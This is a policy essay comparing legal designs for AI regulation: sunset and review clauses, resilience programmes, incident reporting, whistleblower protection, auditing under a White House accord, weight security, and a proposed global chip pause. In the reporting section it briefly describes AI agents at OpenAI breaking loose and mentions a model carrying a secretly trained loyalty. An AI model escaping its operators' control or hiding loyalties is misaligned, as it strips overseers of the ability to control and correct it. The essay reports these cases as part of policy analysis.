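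The damage so far appears limited. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Congress later closed part of the gap by applying the February renewal retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A retroactive renewal could not undo the harm if a ban on publishing dangerous model weights lapsed for six weeks and a developer published some in that time.

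The sunset clause has not led Congress to update the Act either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel wants definitions that cover attacks such as distillation, and suggests renewing the current text for a few years while legislators write them. Congress has instead spent more than a year extending the current text for months at a time.

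### Dates in AI policy

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Two senators briefly agreed on a five-year version, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters failed to revive the idea in that year's defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order with no end date directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

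Once the moratorium expired, states could have regulated again, so its expiry would have moved the law towards stricter rules. That would suit people who fear misuse, but ten years is a very long wait when open models trail the best closed ones by months. If concentration were the larger danger, the moratorium would have helped by sparing small developers the cost of following many different state laws, but it would also have stopped states from restraining the largest companies.

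Several American laws and bills put end dates on exemptions from existing rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Utah's 2024 AI law allows companies to test products under negotiated exemptions. The law itself was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows up to 36 months of testing. Letting these exemptions simply expire is fairly safe, because companies then return to ordinary rules that agencies already know how to enforce. But a company that has built a business on its exemption will fight hard to keep it.

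The EU's AI Act has review clauses but no general expiry date. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years afterwards. Even if it finds a serious problem, the Act stays the same until someone amends it. The Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act expire after five years, but they renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, so the burden is on those who want to end them.

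In 2026, doing nothing would have made EU law stricter. The high-risk duties that the EU ended up postponing were due to apply from August 2, but the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Supporters of the delay had to get it passed before August, just as supporters of a law with a sunset clause have to get it renewed before it expires.

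The Commission originally wanted a sunrise clause with a time limit, under which the duties would start when the standards were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the governments preferred to fix those dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce duties that companies can't easily meet or postpone them a second time. If harm from these systems proves to be the larger danger, people affected by AI in hiring or education will have gone without the Act's main protections for an extra 16 months. If heavy regulation would mainly have strengthened large companies, the delay will have given smaller competitors time to prepare.

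### One AI rule under five designs

Suppose a legislature requires a licence before anyone may publish the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. A milder rule would require independent testing and a public report, but no licence. The table gives invented losses for each year.

| Rule | Loss if misuse dominates | Loss if concentration dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 10 | 40 |
| Testing only | 25 | 15 |
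| No rule | 50 | 10 |

The legislature starts with the licence and reconsiders it after three years. If it then chose the best rule, the total loss over six years would be 60 if misuse dominates and 150 if concentration does, whether the law had a sunset or only a review. The choice between a sunset and a review matters when legislators can't agree. The next table shows the six-year totals if they never pass another bill.

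| Design | What happens without a new law | Misuse dominates | Concentration dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expiry | No rule after year 3 | 180 | 150 |
| Expiry with a named fallback | Testing only after year 3 | 105 | 165 |
| Review without expiry | Licence continues | 60 | 240 |
| Staggered dates | Licence ends after year 3, testing after year 5 | 130 | 160 |
| Early review started by a trigger | Agency chooses correctly after year 1 | 60 | 115 |

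Plain expiry is the worst design if misuse dominates. The figure of 180 is probably too low, since weights published after the third year would keep causing harm after the sixth. *After the sunset* finds that a temporary law can influence behaviour after it ends, so some developers might continue testing their models out of habit, but one developer who stopped could be enough to cause the harm.

Naming a fallback rule leaves the outcome 75 units better if misuse dominates and only 15 units worse if concentration does. It also makes threats to block renewal less effective, because neither side finds the fallback disastrous. Legislators must agree on two rules at the start, though they can sometimes leave the fallback to someone else. After the Watergate scandal, Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials because it feared that presidents would protect their friends.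 By 1999, after Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton, many in both parties feared uncontrolled prosecutors more, and Congress let the law expire. The Justice Department had prepared regulations for special counsels, who had less independence, so there was still a procedure for such investigations.

A licence that is reviewed but never expires suits people who are confident that misuse is the larger danger. It does the most harm if they are wrong, because the review can recommend a change but can't make one. A deadline for publishing the reviewers' findings and a required vote on their main recommendation would help, without letting the licence lapse by accident.

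Staggered dates do moderately well in both cases. Their main advantage is that a dispute about licences need not endanger the testing duty. But they create more deadlines for lobbyists, and an entire law can still expire in stages. Supporters can also use separate votes to make provisions permanent. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, which it had passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

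The early review does best only if the agency has the power to choose between the licence and the testing rule, and chooses well. It might start a review when attacks using published models pass a set number, or when too many independent researchers lose access to capable models. If it chooses wrongly, the total loss is 135 if misuse dominates and 240 if concentration does. The power to act matters more than the early start. If concentration dominates, an agency with the same power that waited until the end of year three and chose correctly would reduce the loss from 240 to 165. Starting two years earlier would reduce it by another 50.

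Legislators who don't fully trust the agency could combine its review with a named fallback, so that the testing rule replaces the licence after three years unless they vote to keep the licence. If concentration is the greater risk and the agency wrongly keeps the licence, the fallback reduces the loss from 240 to 165. If misuse is the greater risk and the agency was right to keep the licence, the loss rises from 60 to 105 whenever the legislature fails to vote. The fallback is worth having if the agency seems likely to favour the companies it licenses, but harmful if the legislature is less reliable than the agency.

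## Public capacity, information and resilience

In the licence example, an early review did best only because the agency chose the right rule. To do that reliably, an agency needs some evidence from outside the companies it regulates and staff who understand AI models. Several writers argue that governments should build this capacity now, along with stronger defences against attack, because both would help whichever danger proves larger.

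A measure dominates doing nothing if it is no worse under either danger. Many sensible measures fail this test. A measure that prevents 10 units of harm from misuse but adds 2 units through concentration of power may well be worth adopting, but its value still depends on which danger turns out to be greater.

### Three arguments for preparing

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. They assume that AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. They also assume that its military uses will force governments to oversee it somehow, and that the institutions needed to do this well take years to build. They argue that a measure would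 be worth funding even if the money had a 95% chance of being wasted and a 5% chance of bringing some benefit.

The last step ignores the chance that a measure does harm. A 5% chance of gaining 1,000 units is worth nothing if it comes with a 5% chance of losing 1,000. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, so their case depends on choosing ones that rarely backfire.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put resilience first in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan had explained the approach in more detail that May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access to models relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough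 that made training cheap could defeat it, while resilience spreads the defences across hospitals, power grids, software companies and suppliers of DNA. After worms began spreading over the internet, defenders relied on better testing, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restricting access to computers. For years, free tools have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can.

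The precedent is encouraging but incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was rough, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites. The older tools mostly found flaws, and people had to work out how to exploit them, but models such as GLM-5.3 can write the attack too.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that don't hand power to a central authority. Buterin (2025) connects the two aims in *d/acc*, arguing that where attacking is easy, people either live with constant danger or accept a protector who may then stay in charge permanently. Easier defence gives people less need of a protector, so on this view the same work reduces both misuse and concentration of power.

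None of these programmes starts with a licence or a ban, but they disagree about whom to trust. Winter and Bullock trust a competent national government supervised by elected politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan want many public and private bodies to act through ordinary lawmaking. Buterin thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger, and points out that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic. Winter and Bullock also want governments to help companies guard their model weights, while Buterin wants broader access to open-weight AI, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). A government could combine parts of these programmes but couldn't adopt all three in full.

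### Reports and whistleblowers

Winter and Bullock propose that companies publish whatever the public can safely see and send more sensitive details to a government office. They say their whole programme would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a rule the Biden administration proposed, under which developers of the most advanced models would have reported their safety test results and how they protected the models' weights. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. The companies accepted the principle, though some asked for changes. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

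The email costs little because those companies already run the tests. A developer that doesn't run them would have to start, and an expense that Google would never notice could matter to a company of 20 people. If concentration is the larger danger, a government should want to keep that smaller company in business. Winter and Bullock concede that audits cost somewhat more than reports. In their summary of the essay, they claim only that such policies impose no "significant costs on innovation", which is easier to defend.

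Reports about models' dangerous abilities help a government prepare for misuse. They protect people against concentration of power only if someone outside the government also sees them. Otherwise, officials learn what the strongest models can do while the public doesn't. But publishing how a safeguard fails could help attackers. A company could immediately publish what its best internal model can do and who is using it, but withhold the method for defeating a safeguard until it has fixed the problem.

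The questions on the form matter as much as who reads the answers. A form that covers only catastrophic attacks will produce evidence for one side of the dispute. It should also cover how long the company has used a model that outsiders can't use, how many researchers it has turned away, and what special access it gives officials.

Companies have most reason to keep quiet when something has gone wrong. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues campaign against building such systems, but they link to reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators. LawAI's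 *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events and that the European reporting duty also has important limits. It gives two more examples of the risk of underreporting, including a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Employees can fill some of these gaps if the law protects them. California's SB 53 adds protection for staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Other employees rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of rule-breaking. A bipartisan federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report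 violations of the AI Act, but it generally doesn't protect those who report a danger that breaks no EU law.

Whistleblower protection comes closer than most measures to helping in both directions. An engineer could use it to report that a model helps with bioweapons, or that someone has trained a secret loyalty into it. However, an employee who learns that the company is helping officials evade the law can't safely report it to those officials. The law should also protect disclosures to legislators and an independent inspector. Winter and Bullock accept that some employees will bring frivolous lawsuits, and that very broad protection could make it easier to take trade secrets.

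### The first state laws and the White House accord

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes the dilemma behind it: legislators may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and it gives public bodies ways to check the disclosures. It has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

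A year after SB 53 passed, the main lessons are about how to run such a law. California still has to decide which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety plans must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The compute thresholds in these laws also have the ageing problem described earlier. The Carnegie report says the state needs more organisations that can test models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The report doesn't show that the law has prevented any harm, and one year is too short to tell.

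The burden of these laws is small partly because they require little. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act essentially require companies to produce safety plans much like the ones they already published voluntarily. The benefit is that companies can no longer quietly stop. States also generally lack the secure systems and staff to use more sensitive reports, so Winter and Bullock want those to go to the federal government. But they oppose cancelling state laws before a federal replacement exists. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so a broad ban on state rules would probably last for years without federal rules to replace them.

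An audit goes further than a published plan, because an outsider checks whether the plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to some:

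- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

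When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies. Even an independent auditor, if hired to check safety controls, might never ask who inside the company can use its strongest model, or for what. If the accord becomes law without requiring auditors to ask this, it will produce evidence about misuse but little about concentration of power.

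### Public expertise

Better evidence is useful only if it could change a decision, so a few good measurements can be more useful than many weak reports. In the earlier choice between banning open release, permitting it, and testing and staging it, a government that thinks both dangers equally likely should choose staging, for an expected loss of 27.5 units. If it knew which danger dominated, it could pick the best rule and lose only 10, so perfect information would reduce the expected loss by 17.5. Evidence that is right 90% of the time would reduce it by 9, and evidence that is right 80% of the time by only 1.5. At 75%, the evidence would not reduce it at all, because the government would choose staging whatever the evidence showed.

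Good measurements need skilled people, and governments struggle to hire them because companies may pay several times as much and public hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock write that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much government money as CAISI, the American testing centre, and that even Britain spends far too little. They want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and a wider mandate. They also suggest a reserve corps of experts from private companies who would advise the government in an emergency.

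The reserve corps could work well against a sudden cyberattack but would work badly in a dispute over the power of the companies that employ its members. This is a practical problem because the pool of experts is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A government could reduce the conflict by recruiting from universities and smaller companies as well, and by keeping reservists out of decisions about their employers.

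Expertise also adds to the state's power. A team that can tell whether a model can break into a network knows a good deal about breaking into networks. Winter and Bullock think skill at testing models is quite unlikely to contribute to bad outcomes. They are probably right about a civilian institute that publishes its results, but less likely to be right about a team inside an intelligence agency. The government never published its researchers' analysis of Fable's safeguards, so officials gained information from their work without being restrained by it.

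Governments can share some of this information with each other. British and American testers already examine models together, which makes it harder for either government to misrepresent a result. Companies also share warnings, and Winter and Bullock propose assuring them that this doesn't break antitrust law. That assurance should cover information about flaws and attacks but not prices, release dates or who gets access, or it would help the leading companies act as a cartel.

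Winter and Bullock would also let an agency define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition as technology changes. The agency could then exempt harmless models as well as add dangerous ones, but officials would have more discretion over who must follow the rules. Winter and Bullock would limit the agency's authority and keep it under political supervision.

### Guarding the weights

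The value of securing models against theft depends, more than its supporters usually admit, on whether misuse or concentration is the larger danger. Security keeps the strongest models from criminals and hostile states, at least until open models catch up, but it also protects the lead of the companies that own those models. Winter and Bullock want the government to write voluntary standards and make them a condition of federal contracts. A small developer might be unable to afford to meet the standards and lose the contracts.

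Secrecy can also weaken the other safeguards. If staff needed security clearances, officials would influence who could work on frontier AI, and an employee who spoke to a journalist could face prosecution. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin criticised "Plan C", in which a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead over everyone else. Strong security would make that plan easier to carry out.

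But some security measures protect against the company itself. If two people from separate departments must approve any copying or retraining of the weights, a single disloyal executive can't steal the model or secretly alter it. Buterin also wants the weights split, presumably so that no single holder could run the model alone. Governments that are unsure which direction the risk runs should prioritize these controls over rules that mainly keep outside researchers away.

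### Patches, air filters and courts

Resilience reduces the loss from being wrong about openness. Suppose better defences halve every loss from misuse in the table of three rules. If misuse dominates, losses are then 50 units under open release (down from 100), 5 under the ban and 15 under staging. The largest regret from open release falls from 90 to 45. Staging still has the lowest expected loss over a wide range of probabilities, but open release is now best if the probability that misuse dominates is below 30%, compared with about 18% before.

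The largest regret from a ban stays at 80, because software updates do nothing about a company or government that has gained too much power. Resilience against that requires courts that officials obey, elections they can lose, and soldiers who may refuse an illegal order. Most proposals for AI resilience focus on attacks and disease. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* is an exception, proposing that the executive branch obtain approval from Congress before using AI in certain high-risk ways.

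Fixing software defends against misuse while giving almost nobody new power. A hospital with updated systems is safer from criminals and from its own government. The difficulty is making the fixes quickly enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that in early December American security agencies published a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. That move may not be quick, since the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s stayed in use for 15 years after the rules changed. Mowshowitz adds that some new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. If so, the time available to install this defence depends partly on a concentration of capability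 that the defence is supposed to make unnecessary.

In medicine, protective measures differ in how much control they give the people who run them. Ventilation and air filters reduce infection from any source and collect no data on the people in the room. Testing a city's wastewater can reveal an outbreak without identifying patients. Screening orders for synthetic DNA stops some attackers but lets the screener delay legitimate biologists. Tracking individuals' infections would help most in a severe outbreak but would leave behind a system that a government could use against its opponents. Buterin would use cryptography to combine people's data without exposing it. Where that isn't ready, a government worried about both outbreaks and abuse of power should start with air filters and wastewater testing.

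It is unclear whether resilience is improving overall. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American power, water and other essential systems are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect those systems against the risks. Funding is starting to arrive, but much of it comes from the AI industry. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". (A $25 billion commitment that the foundation announced in 2025 also covered health research.) A hospital benefits from a repaired system whoever pays, but defenders who rely on one company for money and models may hesitate to criticise it.

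### When preparation replaces action

Knowing about a danger doesn't oblige anyone to respond. The American government, for example, tested Kimi K3 without first saying what result would make it act. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people who disagree about AI's future mostly agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They add that, as of May 2026, the federal government had still taken no concrete action on any of these.

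They blame the number of people who must cooperate. Resilience needs legislation, funding and work by several agencies and by local hospitals and utilities, while a president can restrict one company with a letter. This may explain why governments turn to restrictions first, even when they have good reasons to prefer resilience. RAND treats the management of large AI risks as one of five races between nations, which might motivate politicians to invest in resilience.

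Preparation can also become an excuse for delay. An official who opposes any rule can always ask for another year of evidence, and a company that fears limits has good reason to support reporting instead. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if the need becomes clear, but people who fear different dangers will disagree about when that is. A law that funds testing should therefore also set a date by which officials must publish a decision on the results and their reasons for it, even if they decide to loosen a rule or do nothing.

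### If there is too little time

Winter and Bullock's assumptions are in tension. If good institutions take years to build and transformative AI arrives in three, much of the capacity will come too late. Resilience has the same problem. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the dangers now confined to the best models. These open models trail the best ones by a few months, which is too little time for a country to replace every old hospital computer.

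Buterin considers this the most compelling objection to d/acc. One answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, giving them a strong reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, Buterin would build the means to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people strengthen their defences. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that stops it from running unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. Each approval would cover all such chips, so the bodies could not shut down some and leave others running.

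This all-or-nothing design protects against favouritism. Nobody could use it to shut down one company and spare its rivals, or to restore access for a list of approved American organisations, as the Commerce Secretary did in June. But since all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI computing, and might threaten to do so for unrelated reasons. A military with its own unrestricted chips would gain an enormous advantage during a pause. Existing models would also keep running on consumer hardware, so a pause would be less effective against ordinary misuse than against a dangerous new model.

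### When agencies use what they have built

A more basic objection from people who fear government power is that officials who hold a power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their programme partly because the government had used its existing ones to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They argue that the measures they kept, such as reporting and testing, don't lend themselves to abuse in the same way.

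The June shutdown supports part of their answer. The Commerce Department cut off Fable using an old power over exports and a report from one of Anthropic's investors, and needed no new testing centre or reporting law. Keeping a government ignorant doesn't stop it from acting drastically, and may make its actions cruder. But with better information, officials would also have known which companies were easiest to pressure, and they might not have used that information only to be more careful.

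One precaution is to separate the people who measure risks from those who can give orders. A testing institute could have secure funding, a duty to publish, and no power to block a release. A different agency would have to cite the institute's findings before it restricted anything. Officials could still ignore a finding, but courts and legislators could see that they had. Winter and Bullock also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that fail tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. Such tests would be hard to design because lawyers often disagree about what is legal, but a system that failed even the obvious cases would be unfit for a police force or an army.

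Requiring Congress to approve high-risk government AI would put a stronger check on the executive but slow the government down. Legislators couldn't meet in time to respond to an attack that spreads within minutes. They could approve a defensive system beforehand, limit it to protecting government networks, and require a new vote before anyone used it for surveillance.
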